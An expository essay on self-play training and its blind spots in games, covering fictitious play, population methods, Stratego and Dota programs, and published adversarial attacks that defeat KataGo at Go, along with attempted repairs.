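Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, instead computes a best response to the average of all earlier versions. The table compares the two methods, and its last column gives the average payoff of a best response to the moves so far. When two responses are equally good, the learner takes the one it did not play in the previous round.

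| Round | Answer to the latest version | Answer to the average | Totals for the averaging learner (rock, paper, scissors) | Best response gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Paper | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Scissors | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | Rock | Scissors | 1, 2, 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Paper | Scissors | 1, 2, 2 | 0.20 |
| 6 | Scissors | Scissors | 1, 2, 3 | 0.17 |
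| 7 | Rock | Rock | 2, 2, 3 | 0.14 |
| 8 | Paper | Rock | 3, 2, 3 | 0.13 |
| 9 | Scissors | Rock | 4, 2, 3 | 0.11 |
| 10 | Rock | Paper | 4, 3, 3 | 0.10 |

The totals after round 10 are those after round 1 plus three of each move. Adding equal numbers of all three moves doesn't change which response is best, so the pattern repeats every nine rounds. A best response never gets more than one win ahead over the whole history, so its advantage per game shrinks as the history grows, to at most 0.001 after 1,000 rounds. Julia Robinson proved, also in 1951, that the average approaches equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game.

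Only the average of the learner's versions becomes safe, though. In round 1,000, the latest version still plays a single move and loses every game to an opponent who plays the move that beats it. Rudolph and colleagues explain that to play the average in a longer game, a program has to pick one of its past versions at random before each game and use it until the game ends. AlphaZero instead plays its latest network. Each round of fictitious play also requires an exact best response, and finding one in Go would be a huge learning problem in itself.

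Go, however, is a more favourable case than rock-paper-scissors, because both players see everything. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, reports that self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games where nothing is hidden, but may cycle in games with hidden information, such as poker. The reason is that correct values can spread backwards from the end of the game, as they tend to in AlphaZero's training. But they reach the empty board without gaps only if training returns to every position until the program values it correctly. No program can do that in Go, so it matters a great deal which positions training returns to.

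### A wrong reply that self-play never tests

Take a game of at most two moves. The first player either stops, which makes the game a draw, or attacks. After an attack, the second player either blocks or captures. A learner that plays both sides has formed these estimates:

| Line of play | True payoff to the first player | Learner's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, then block | −1 | −0.8 |
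| Attack, then capture | +1 | −0.9 |

When it moves second, the learner would answer an attack by capturing, because it rates a capture as slightly worse for the attacker than a block. When it moves first, it therefore expects −0.9 from attacking, so it stops. Every training game is a draw, as the learner predicted, so training has nothing to correct. Two perfect players would also draw every game, so nobody could spot the problem from the results. If an outsider attacks, however, the learner captures and loses. The outsider can win every game as first player and draws as second, so the learner's exploitability is (1 − 0)/2, or one half.

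A short search would expose this mistake, because the rules settle the result within two moves. In Go, the result may come a hundred moves after the capture, which is usually too far for a search to reach. Random exploration would also help, since one accidental attack would reveal the bad reply. But it seldom produces the long plans that an attack in Go may need.

Economists have studied the same problem in people. Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, define a state in which each player responds optimally to beliefs about the others that are correct about everything that happens in play. Beliefs about situations that never arise in play can be false, and no player sees anything that contradicts them. Fudenberg and Kamada (2015) note that such beliefs can persist even when the players observe how every game ends, as self-play programs do.

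The economists' players may be wrong about how others would respond, but the learner is wrong about who is winning, which is harder to correct by reasoning. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine refined the concept by letting players use what they know about their opponents' payoffs to predict replies to moves nobody has made. Tree search gives a Go program a similar ability, but far from the end of the game the payoffs it uses are the network's own estimates.

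Levine and Fudenberg claimed a theorem about when a self-confirming equilibrium has a Nash outcome, but *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) gives a counterexample. Even a learner whose self-play games end exactly as they would under perfect play can be easy to beat, as the two-move game shows.

The equilibrium guarantee requires correct play in every position an opponent can force. Suppose each side moves five times and always has ten legal moves. Against a fixed strategy without randomness, an opponent can choose among 100,000 sequences of moves, and the strategy must respond soundly to all of them. Two copies of the strategy that always play their highest-rated moves against each other produce only one of these sequences. Exploration adds others, mostly close to that one. Premise 2 therefore can't rest on the equilibrium theorem alone.

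### Whether skill removes cycles

If Go players could be ranked so that anyone who beats a strong player also beats everyone weaker, then beating the previous version would be progress against all opponents. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) call a game transitive if every player has a rating and the payoff between two players is the difference in their ratings. They call a game cyclic if each player's wins against some opponents balance its losses against others. They prove that any symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

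Their disc game is purely cyclic. Each player is a point v = (v₁, v₂) on a disc, and its payoff against w is v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. This is positive, meaning v wins, whenever w lies less than half a turn counterclockwise from v. If each new version of a learner beats the previous one, the learner will circle the disc clockwise forever.

Balduzzi and colleagues also warn against judging a game only from the players one has seen. Someone who had only watched rock play paper would conclude that paper was the better player. No matter how many Go programs fit into a ranking, a new kind of opponent might still beat a higher-ranked program and lose to a lower-ranked one.

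*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) is more optimistic about strong players. It pictures a game as a spinning top, where height represents skill and the width at each height represents the amount of cycling among players of that skill. The top is widest in the middle and narrows toward its upper end, where skill decides nearly everything. If this is right, self-play should have less trouble with cycles as its players improve.

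The middle can be enormously wide. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In their construction, each player first fills the 180 points on its own half of the board in an order that encodes an identity number of about 1,000 bits. Each player then reads the other's number and plays to win or lose according to a fixed list of who should beat whom. No serious player would use these strategies, which fits the claim that most cycling occurs well below the top.

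The evidence that the tip is narrow comes from nine games. In most of them, Czarnecki and colleagues built about 1,000 players from standard search programs. They varied the search depth and the random choices, and made some players try to lose. They then found the equilibrium mixture of all the players, set aside its members as the top group, and repeated this with the rest. The groups were largest at middling skill and shrank toward the top. But the Go boards were only 3-by-3 and 4-by-4, and none of the search programs had trained to beat one particular opponent, so a sample like this could easily miss a specialist.

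Wang and colleagues point to their own results as a counterexample to this picture, since KataGo beats professionals, their adversary beats KataGo, and most amateurs beat the adversary. This doesn't refute the picture at perfect play, where cycles have to vanish because a perfect player loses to nobody on average. But we don't know how close KataGo is to perfect play, and we can infer little about that from its being far better than every human. Czarnecki and colleagues themselves argue that cycles can hurt algorithms more than people, because an algorithm that only has to beat a given set of opponents may find a weak strategy that does so.

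### Training against a population

If beating the latest version is not enough, a program can train against many opponents. Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced a general method for this in 2017, called policy-space response oracles. It keeps a population of trained players and plays them against each other to fill in a table of results. It then treats the choice of player as a small game, with the table as its payoffs, and computes the equilibrium mixture of players. Finally, it uses reinforcement learning to train a new player to beat that mixture, adds the new player to the population, and repeats the process.

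In rock-paper-scissors, if the population contains only rock, the method adds paper, which beats it. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to play paper every time, so the method adds scissors next. With all three in the population, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No new player can beat that, so the method has solved the game in three steps. Fictitious play follows the same scheme, except that it adds a best response to an equal mixture of all past players, while plain self-play considers only the latest player.

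Balduzzi and colleagues compared these approaches on Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players secretly divide ten coins among three areas and whoever wins more areas wins. The population methods greatly outperformed self-play, but the comparison was somewhat unfair because it set whole populations against only self-play's final player. When the researchers kept all the players self-play had produced, self-play did slightly better in Blotto than training against either the equilibrium mixture or the equal mixture. It still lost to a new variant that trains each useful player against the opponents it already beats or ties, which pushes the population toward more varied styles.

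The most ambitious population of this kind produced AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a game in which players build economies and armies in real time. Many strategies in the game beat one rival strategy but lose to another. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that the agents first learned to imitate human games, then trained to win as often as possible against a mixture of opponents. This league included exploiters, whose role was to find weaknesses in the other agents so that those weaknesses would be exposed during training. DeepMind (2019) reported that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official server, which is extremely strong but not superhuman. Because AlphaStar started from human games, it is weaker evidence than AlphaZero for what self-generated data can do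 alone.

In principle, a league handles the two-move game because an exploiter would learn to attack, which would force the main player to learn to block. But this works only if the exploiter finds the attack. The guarantee behind policy-space response oracles likewise depends on each new player being a true best response. If reinforcement learning misses a hard-to-find weakness, the population will look complete but still have that weakness.

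### Stratego and games with hidden information

Stratego is a harder test for self-play than Go in one respect. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, in more than 10³³ possible ways, and a piece reveals its type only in battle. Good play requires bluffing and randomness, so a learner can cycle between strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's DeepNash, which used a modified form of self-play to damp this cycling and reached the top three on the Gravon website.

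Rudolph and colleagues give the update rule of a later method, magnetic mirror descent, which makes it easy to see what damping does:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{A\sim\pi}\,q(A) \;-\; \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) \;-\; \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t).$$

Here π is the new set of move probabilities, q(A) is the estimated value of move A, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term favours moves that currently do well. The second pulls the strategy toward a fixed reference ρ, such as choosing moves at random, and the third prevents large jumps from the current strategy πₜ. In rock-paper-scissors, maximizing the first term alone gives the endless cycle. With suitable damping, the strategy spirals in toward playing each move a third of the time. Random play is not the equilibrium in most games, so the pull toward it has to weaken as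 training goes on.

The Stratego program Ataraxos uses damping of this kind. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) report that it won 15, lost 1 and drew 4 of 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, whom they describe as the most decorated Stratego player of all time. They told Niemeijer in advance that the program would not adapt to him, spread the games over three weeks so that he could prepare, and paid him extra for wins and draws. He therefore had the opportunity and incentive to find a weakness and exploit it repeatedly.

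DeepNash never faced such a test on Gravon. It won 42 of its 50 games there, but Sokota and colleagues point out that its opponents were far from the top level and didn't know they were playing a program, let alone one with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and its losses included games against most of the highest-ranked players it met. Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games at the 2025 championship. Training it cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash.

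Sokota and colleagues took steps to prepare Ataraxos for opponents unlike itself. They trained one of its networks on self-play games to predict the opponent's hidden pieces, and randomly switched off parts of the network during training so that it would generalize better to positions that arise against very different players, such as humans. They also kept the search from straying far from the strategy learned in self-play. Ataraxos had an Elo rating of 2,095 without search and 2,218 with its normal search. When the researchers removed the restraint on the search, the rating fell to 1,733, because the search relied too heavily on opponents playing as Ataraxos does and exploited quirks in its own network that other opponents didn't share.

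Hidden information may also help self-play, because a good Stratego player has to vary its moves, so copies of the program keep entering branches that copies of a Go program would abandon. Sokota and colleagues found that relaxing the damping too quickly made the program's play predictable and often easy to exploit. This fits the idea that variety protects a program, although predictable play is itself a weakness in a game of bluffing.

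Simple methods have since worked elsewhere too. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information, in seven days on four graphics processors. The training used a policy-gradient method, which raises the probability of moves that turn out better than expected, and rewarded only winning. The program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and ranked first on a public ladder every week for two months.

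All of these matches measure performance against particular people. Rudolph and colleagues measured exploitability exactly, in five games small enough to compute the best response, including versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. In about 7,000 training runs with seven algorithms, well-tuned policy-gradient methods were at least as hard to exploit as methods based on fictitious play or policy-space response oracles, and usually harder. DeepNash's algorithm didn't beat them either. So population training is not always necessary, and self-play that looks naive can do well if its damping is right. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) provide some theoretical support for this in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*. They prove that in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information, self-play with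 one such method produces strategies that come close to the equilibrium of a damped version of the game, though the last strategy need not be the closest.

Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of their five games are rather alike, that they tested only the original versions of some rival methods, and that every algorithm might have improved with longer training. The games have between 6 and 27 million situations that a player can distinguish, and each run lasted 10 million steps, so a run could visit a substantial share of them. In Go, a run can visit almost none of the possible situations, and nobody can compute the best response, so researchers can only train an opponent against a Go program and see how often it wins. The result is a lower limit on exploitability, since a better opponent might win more often. A failed attempt may only mean that the search for a weakness was too short.

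## Attacks that defeat superhuman Go programs

An adversary is a program trained only to beat one fixed opponent, called the victim. Because the victim never changes, the adversary can treat it as part of the environment and learn by ordinary trial and reward. Adversaries have won while playing very badly. If premise 2 held, and self-play had already produced whatever an opponent might choose, an adversary could win only by playing better Go than its victim.

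### Opponents that win by lying down

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, first tried this on simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had trained by self-play against randomly chosen earlier versions of the blocker for at least 680 million time steps. The adversary, which replaced the blocker, trained for only 20 million. It never learned to stand up and instead lay on the ground in a contorted position, but the runner usually failed to get past.

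To find out why, Gleave and colleagues also tested a runner that couldn't see its opponent. They replaced the runner's information about the blocker's position with a fixed value from the start of a typical game.

| | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the runner that cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

Seeing its opponent helps the runner against a normal blocker but makes it do much worse against the adversary. So the adversary wins by affecting what the runner observes, and rarely by physically blocking it.

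Self-play only shows the runner opponents that run and block, yet a blocker that moved at random, or did not move at all, won less than 1% of its games. Unfamiliar behaviour generally did not defeat the runner unless someone had optimized it to do so. The method was less successful in simulated sumo, where a player who falls loses. The adversary learned to kneel, which worked very well against one of three victims but worse than a normal opponent against the other two. Further training against an adversary protected a victim from that adversary, but repeating the attack produced a new one that won by different means.

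These humanoids were far from superhuman, and they acted without looking ahead. Greater skill, or a search, might have saved them.

Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, tested both with a reproduction of AlphaZero for Go. They first checked their training method on small games where the exact best response is known, and it achieved about 95% or more of the possible gain against strategies close to equilibrium. In Go, they trained adversaries against two versions of AlphaZero that differed in how their value output was trained. The stronger version won about 77% of the games between them but was easier to exploit. It lost roughly 40% of its games to its adversary, while the weaker version lost only about 20%.

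The adversary did much better when it practised first on a victim with very little search and then on victims with progressively more. Timbers and colleagues report a win rate of around 90% for this approach. Wang and colleagues interpret the same results as a 90% win rate against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits per move. They estimate that the 800-visit version was between a leading professional and slightly superhuman in strength. This left some doubt about whether the same approach would beat a clearly superhuman program.

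### Training against a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They assumed an attacker who can give KataGo's network any position and read its output, but can't see its weights. Anyone who runs a copy of the program has at least this much access. They also assumed that the network stays the same however often it loses.

The adversary learns from search results and game outcomes, much as AlphaZero does, but it plays its training games against KataGo. It trains only on positions where it is to move, because otherwise it would also learn to imitate KataGo.

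The adversary also searches differently. In self-play, a program can reasonably predict its opponent's replies with its own network, because the opponent is a copy of it. The adversary instead draws those replies from KataGo's policy. Suppose a move wins against a reply that KataGo's policy gives a 98% probability and loses against another with a 2% probability. An ordinary search that found the second reply would reject the move, but the adversary's search values it at 0.98 − 0.02 = +0.96, so the adversary plays it.

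This prediction is exact when KataGo plays without search, but it underestimates KataGo's skill when KataGo does search. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns inside the adversary's own search. It predicts better, but it multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses, so they mostly used the version that needs less computation.

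The adversary that Wang and colleagues trained starts with random weights and a small network, which takes about a forty-eighth as much computation per evaluation as the strongest KataGo network they attacked. At first it would lose every game against the finished KataGo, and it might never find a strategy that works. KataGo's developers have published networks from all stages of its training, so Wang and colleagues began with a weak early network and moved on to a later one whenever the adversary won more than half its games. Once it could beat the strongest network playing without search, they raised KataGo's search in stages, eventually to 131,072 visits per move. The adversary also predicts the final score and the owner of each point, as KataGo does, so it can learn something even from games it loses.

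Wang and colleagues tracked how much computation the adversary used and checked whether it could beat players much weaker than KataGo. They did this to tell whether the adversary had found a flaw in KataGo or had simply become a better player, as might happen with enough training against any program.

### Winning by passing

The first adversary exploited a flaw in how KataGo ends games. The adversary secured one corner and let KataGo spread over the rest of the board, but left a few of its own stones there that any human would consider dead. It then passed, and KataGo passed as well, which ended the game.

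Under automatic scoring, the large empty areas on KataGo's side of the board counted for neither player because the adversary had stray stones there. The adversary's corner had no KataGo stones in it, so it counted in full, which was enough to win.

This adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, which plays at about the level of a weak professional. Even a little search made KataGo harder to beat. When KataGo used 8 visits per move, the adversary won 88% of games if it predicted KataGo's search exactly, and 15% if it used the prediction that took less computation.

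Some Go players didn't accept this as a defeat. Two humans who reached the same position would agree that the stray stones were dead and that KataGo had won easily. To these players, the attack exploits a quirk of computer scoring and shows nothing about KataGo's understanding of Go.

The objection is fair for Go as people play it, but KataGo was trained to play under computer rules. They were the most common rules in its training, and the network receives the rules in force as part of its input. Wang and colleagues had also switched off the optional features that make it play more like a human. Under the computer rules, passing was a mistake that lost a won game. If they had found no other flaw, it would be reasonable to treat this one as an isolated bug.

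Wang and colleagues then fixed the flaw by hand. They stopped KataGo from passing while it had a legal move outside territory that was already completely secure. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this defended version. In ordinary play, the defended version was only slightly weaker than the original, winning 461 of 1,000 games against it at 2,048 visits.

The fix created a smaller weakness. Sometimes two opposing groups share their last empty points in a way that makes whoever plays there first lose stones, so both players should leave the area alone. The defended KataGo can't pass, so it eventually has to play there. In one example, this turned a win by 8.5 points into a loss by 25.5. An adversary that started from an early KataGo network learned to set up such positions, but it couldn't beat the original KataGo, which passes instead. The main adversary found a more serious weakness.

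### Winning by capturing a ring

Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary from scratch against the defended KataGo. The adversary learned the cyclic attack, in which it gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group and then captures that group.

A ring of stones has liberties both inside and outside it. To capture the ring, the attacker has to fill all of them, which requires stones inside the ring that survive long enough to do so. The defender can usually prevent this, for example by making two eyes, capturing the stones inside, or breaking through the stones outside. These defences take moves, however, and a player who thinks the ring is already safe will play elsewhere.

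*Cyclic attack*, a collection of game records from the project, includes a game in which the adversary played Black against the defended KataGo at 4,096 visits. The game went roughly as follows.

1. Black's stones drew White into surrounding them, and White's surrounding stones joined up into a ring.
2. Black gradually surrounded the ring from the outside. White could have saved it at this stage, but played on as though it needed no help.
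3. Black filled the remaining liberties until it was too late for White to make the ring safe.
4. Black captured the ring, and the score swung from a comfortable lead for White to a hopeless deficit.
5. The players filled in the rest of the board, because the defended KataGo could not pass early. Black won by 108.5 points after 373 moves, having captured 56 stones and lost 3.

KataGo badly misjudges these positions. For most of such a game, it typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate then collapses, often only one move before the capture. Averaged over the games the adversary won, KataGo's forecasts became about as accurate as in self-play only 40 to 50 moves before the end, or around move 325 or 330 in a 373-move game. In one randomly selected game, its forecast swung back and forth from move 248 to move 272 during a ko fight, in which the players take turns recapturing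 a single stone and must play elsewhere before each recapture. The adversary's forecasts changed much more slowly and were less confident.

This is a much larger version of the mistake in the two-move game. For most of the Go game, the capture is too many moves ahead for KataGo's search to find.

The objection about scoring does not apply to this attack, because the adversary captures the ring during play, before scoring, and the capture would also count in a game between humans. Wang and colleagues also checked that the adversary wasn't still winning by the passing trick, and it did just as well against the original KataGo as against the defended version.

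### How much search helps

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo surpasses the best humans at somewhat more than 128 visits per move, and that at 512 visits its rating is more than 600 Elo points above the top human's. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout, with the following results against the original KataGo.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
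| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

Against the defended version at 4,096 visits, the adversary won 95.7% of 1,052 games. The last two rows of the table rest on only 50 games each, so the adversary's true win rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from just under 60% to over 80%. More search clearly helps, and KataGo judged the decisive positions more accurately when it searched more, but even at ten million visits it lost more games than it won. Searching that much takes about 2,400 times as much work as searching 4,096 visits, and a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

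Search helped the adversary itself only a little. The adversary performed best with between 128 and 600 visits, and more visits did not help and may have hurt. This fits the idea that it won because it had learned to exploit KataGo's mistakes, with little need to calculate further ahead.

Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% as much, won 94% of games against the defended KataGo at 4,096 visits. These percentages overstate how much experience the adversary needed, because much of the computation went to running KataGo's search in the later stages of training. The adversary played about a million training games, compared with KataGo's 57 million.

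The adversary tends to win or lose by a large share of the board's 361 points. In the ten published games against the defended KataGo at 4,096 visits, it won eight, seven of them by more than 100 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points. If KataGo avoids the trap, the adversary has no other way to win.

The attack also depends on particular features of the victim's network. An adversary that could beat the strongest KataGo network could also beat a version from about a quarter of the way through its training, but it did badly against a version from near the beginning. Attacks that worked on the early version failed on the later ones, so KataGo's weaknesses had changed as it trained. As with the humanoids, playing strangely was usually not enough to win. Wang and colleagues tried several simple scripted strategies, and none worked well against the defended KataGo, although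 one that played along the edge won almost half its games as White against the original.

### Beginners, experts and other Go programs

Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, played the cyclic adversary twice and won by 65.5 and 36.5 points. He beat the passing adversary by more than 250 points both times. *Human games*, the project's collection of games involving people, notes that the adversary was at a disadvantage because it predicted Wang's moves as if he were KataGo. The team doubted that better predictions would have let it win. Novices who played it on a public server also won.

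The adversary did poorly against other programs it had not trained against. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Even these results are surprising for such a weak player, since ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. But the low win rates could suggest that other programs have the flaw only in a mild form.

The results of Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who learned the attack from the adversary's games, suggest otherwise. He played 15 games on the Go server KGS against its strongest available bot, JBXKata005, which runs a modified KataGo and had no connection with the researchers. He won 14. In the other, he still captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

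He also won a game after giving the bot nine extra stones. By contrast, Shin Jin-seo, the best human player, needed a two-stone handicap in his own favour to beat KataGo by ordinary means. A professional given nine extra stones would almost certainly beat any human or machine.

Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, winning six of nine games at 4,096 visits and another at 100,000. Nine games is a small sample, but his win rate was far above the adversary's 6.1%. The adversary assumes its opponent will reply as KataGo would, so Leela Zero's replies constantly upset its plans. A person who understands why the ring can be captured can adjust. The adversary's low scores are therefore probably due more to its inflexibility than to the safety of the other programs. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai, so the problem isn't specific to KataGo. An attacker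 could use weaknesses found in a downloadable program against one that isn't available to download.

### What the win rates measure

These win rates put a lower limit on KataGo's exploitability. At 4,096 visits, the cyclic adversary's average payoff was 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946. If the adversary played each colour equally often, KataGo's exploitability in these conditions was at least about 0.95 out of a maximum of 1, even though KataGo was clearly superhuman.

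The experiment did not measure how often KataGo would run into the same trouble against ordinary opponents, because the adversary had trained to bring about a ring in every game. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. A player who uses KataGo to review club games could reasonably keep trusting it almost all the time.

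Premise 2 is that self-play produces the situations a system will meet in deployment, even when others choose them. The part about others choosing them is false for Go. KataGo's self-play may well have covered the positions most of its users would show it, but it didn't prepare KataGo for an opponent who had studied the program.

### A public trial of OpenAI Five

A trial of OpenAI Five gives a better idea of how a self-play program does against many ordinary opponents who are trying to win. The program played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes ten months of training in which the program played its latest version in 80% of games and older versions in the rest. The training also varied the heroes and their equipment, to prepare the program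 for the range of strategies humans might use. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions two games to none.

Berner and colleagues recognized that two wins against one team were little evidence of how the program would do against creative or unusual opponents. An earlier OpenAI program for the one-against-one version of the game had been vulnerable to clever strategies. To find out whether the new one was too, OpenAI let anyone play it online for four days. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that the program did not learn during the event, so a team that found a weakness could use it again.

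The program played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%. Its 42 losses came against 29 teams. In 3,140 of its wins, the humans had abandoned the game, sometimes before it properly began. Without those games, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99%.

One team beat the program ten times and three others won three games in a row, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). These counts don't quite fit the official totals, because they would leave only 23 wins for the other 25 winning teams. But if the figure of ten is right, one team caused almost a quarter of the program's losses. It may have found a weakness it could exploit repeatedly, or it may just have been very good.

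For most opponents, then, this self-play program was close to unbeatable, although the game was restricted to 17 of its 117 heroes. But the trial was tiny as a search for hidden weaknesses. GamesBeat's *OpenAI Dota* reports a total playing time of 10.7 years, roughly what the program's self-play generated every 12 minutes. The average team in the trial had two or three games to find a way of winning, while the Go adversary had about a million against KataGo, so KataGo would probably have passed a trial like that too.

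## Explaining and repairing the blind spots in Go

KataGo got almost no practice with large rings in self-play, but that alone doesn't explain why it lost. It had played tens of millions of games full of groups that lived and died, and an amateur who understands ordinary groups can see that a ring with few liberties left is in danger. If premise 3 of the coverage argument is right and competence extends to situations that training rarely or never produced, KataGo should have handled the rings correctly too. Researchers can test an explanation of why it didn't by trying the repair that should work if the explanation is right.

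### Four explanations of the flaw

David Wu, KataGo's developer, emphasizes that rings are rare and varied. A ring can be large or small, with a big eye, a small eye or none. The group inside it may be alive, dead or undecided, and the ring may also be in a race to capture another group outside. Different combinations require different moves. Ordinary fights vary just as much, but self-play produces them all the time. It produces too few rings for the network to learn them well, and what the network learns from other fights doesn't carry over to rings.

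Wu also suggested that the type of network might cause the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, as do the other open-source programs that lose to the attack. Each layer updates every point on the board using only nearby points, so information about a large group spreads across the board in short steps. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes Wu's proposal that the network learns a local rule for judging whether a group is alive, and that the rule fails on larger groups.

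A local rule for counting liberties could fail specifically on rings. Suppose the network keeps two running totals at each stone, one for the liberties to its left along the group and one for those to its right. On a simple chain of stones, adding the two totals gives the right answer. On a ring, the stones to the left are also the stones to the right, so the totals would travel around the ring and count the same liberties repeatedly. The network would then greatly overestimate how safe the ring is.

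Alternatively, self-play may provide too narrow a range of opponents. If the network rates rings as safe, neither side tries to capture one and the mistake goes untested, as in the two-move game. That would also make rings rare in self-play, so this explanation is compatible with Wu's first. But it would be a reason to train against different opponents, whereas Wu's explanation is a reason to add more rings.

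The last explanation is that the blind spots come from deep learning in general. Image classifiers and language models, which learn quite differently from KataGo, also fail badly on inputs designed to fool them. Perhaps deep networks don't form the general concepts that people do, even when they train on plenty of examples.

Tseng and colleagues tested three repairs and had reasons to hope that at least one would work. Go programs are far stronger than humans, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the researchers had a known weakness to start from. People can also easily learn to defend against the ring attack by capturing the stones inside the ring in time.

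Researchers wanted a Go program that makes no game-losing blunders an ordinary human player would avoid, and that an adversary trained with little compute cannot reliably beat. They also tested whether a program could overcome its weaknesses by searching more.

### Hand-written rings

KataGo's developers had already begun the most obvious repair. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the original ring attack. Go players online found other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged. The developers added those too, and the share of games with such starting positions grew to a few tenths of a percent.

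This stopped the original adversary from winning. But Wang and colleagues then trained that adversary further against a KataGo network from May 2023, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits per move. Tseng and colleagues also trained adversaries against two later networks. The table shows the results for the adversary trained against each network. All of these adversaries still captured rings.

| KataGo network | Time since ring positions were added | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins at 65,536 visits |
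|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | not reported |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 27% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 56% |

The percentages show that 17 months of practice with rings had not removed KataGo's weakness. Their rise doesn't show that KataGo was getting worse, because the adversaries differed in how they trained and which kind of ring they built.

The December 2023 network lost to an adversary that built almost the same shape inside the ring in every game. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's new training had left fewer ways to attack it, so the adversary had to specialize. In February 2024, Wu added positions from this adversary's games to KataGo's training. By May, the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. The next adversary beat the May network with a larger, oblong ring.

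A human would see these attacks as the same trick. *Positional adversarial training*, a collection of annotated games from the project, includes games in which Kellin Pelrine copied the new adversaries' methods. With the fixed inner shape, he failed more than 20 times before beating the December 2023 network at 512 visits. With the larger ring, he beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

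KataGo practised these positions a lot, even though they made up only a small share of its games. Its training data grew by about 1.26 billion positions between the last network before the repair and the May 2024 network. If the games that started from rings contributed in proportion to their number, even a 0.08% share would have supplied about a million positions. This practice was enough for KataGo to learn the rings it trained on, but not the general idea.

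Wu's emphasis on variety helps to explain this. When 0.08% of training games start from rings, an opponent who brings about a ring in every game makes rings at most about 1,250 times as common as they were in training. For the frequency bound, that would be a big improvement on a factor of a million. But the opponent can choose a kind of ring that appears in hardly any of those games, and for that kind the factor may still be very large. Adding examples therefore protects the program only as far as it generalizes from one kind of ring to another.

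### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary from an early version of the original one, which had not yet learned to capture rings, in the hope that it would find something new. It did, and won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which they estimate this network becomes superhuman. Training this adversary took 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

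In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't capture one stone in return, as it normally would. If the adversary plays Black, the trap works as follows.

1. Black has a group inside White's territory that cannot make two eyes and is therefore dead.
2. White adds a stone next to one of its own stones beside this group, and Black can now capture both.
3. Black captures the two stones.
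4. White would normally capture one stone in return. But this would recreate the board as it stood before White's gift, and the rule against repeating positions forbids it.
5. Black uses the extra move to make a second eye, and the dead group comes back to life.

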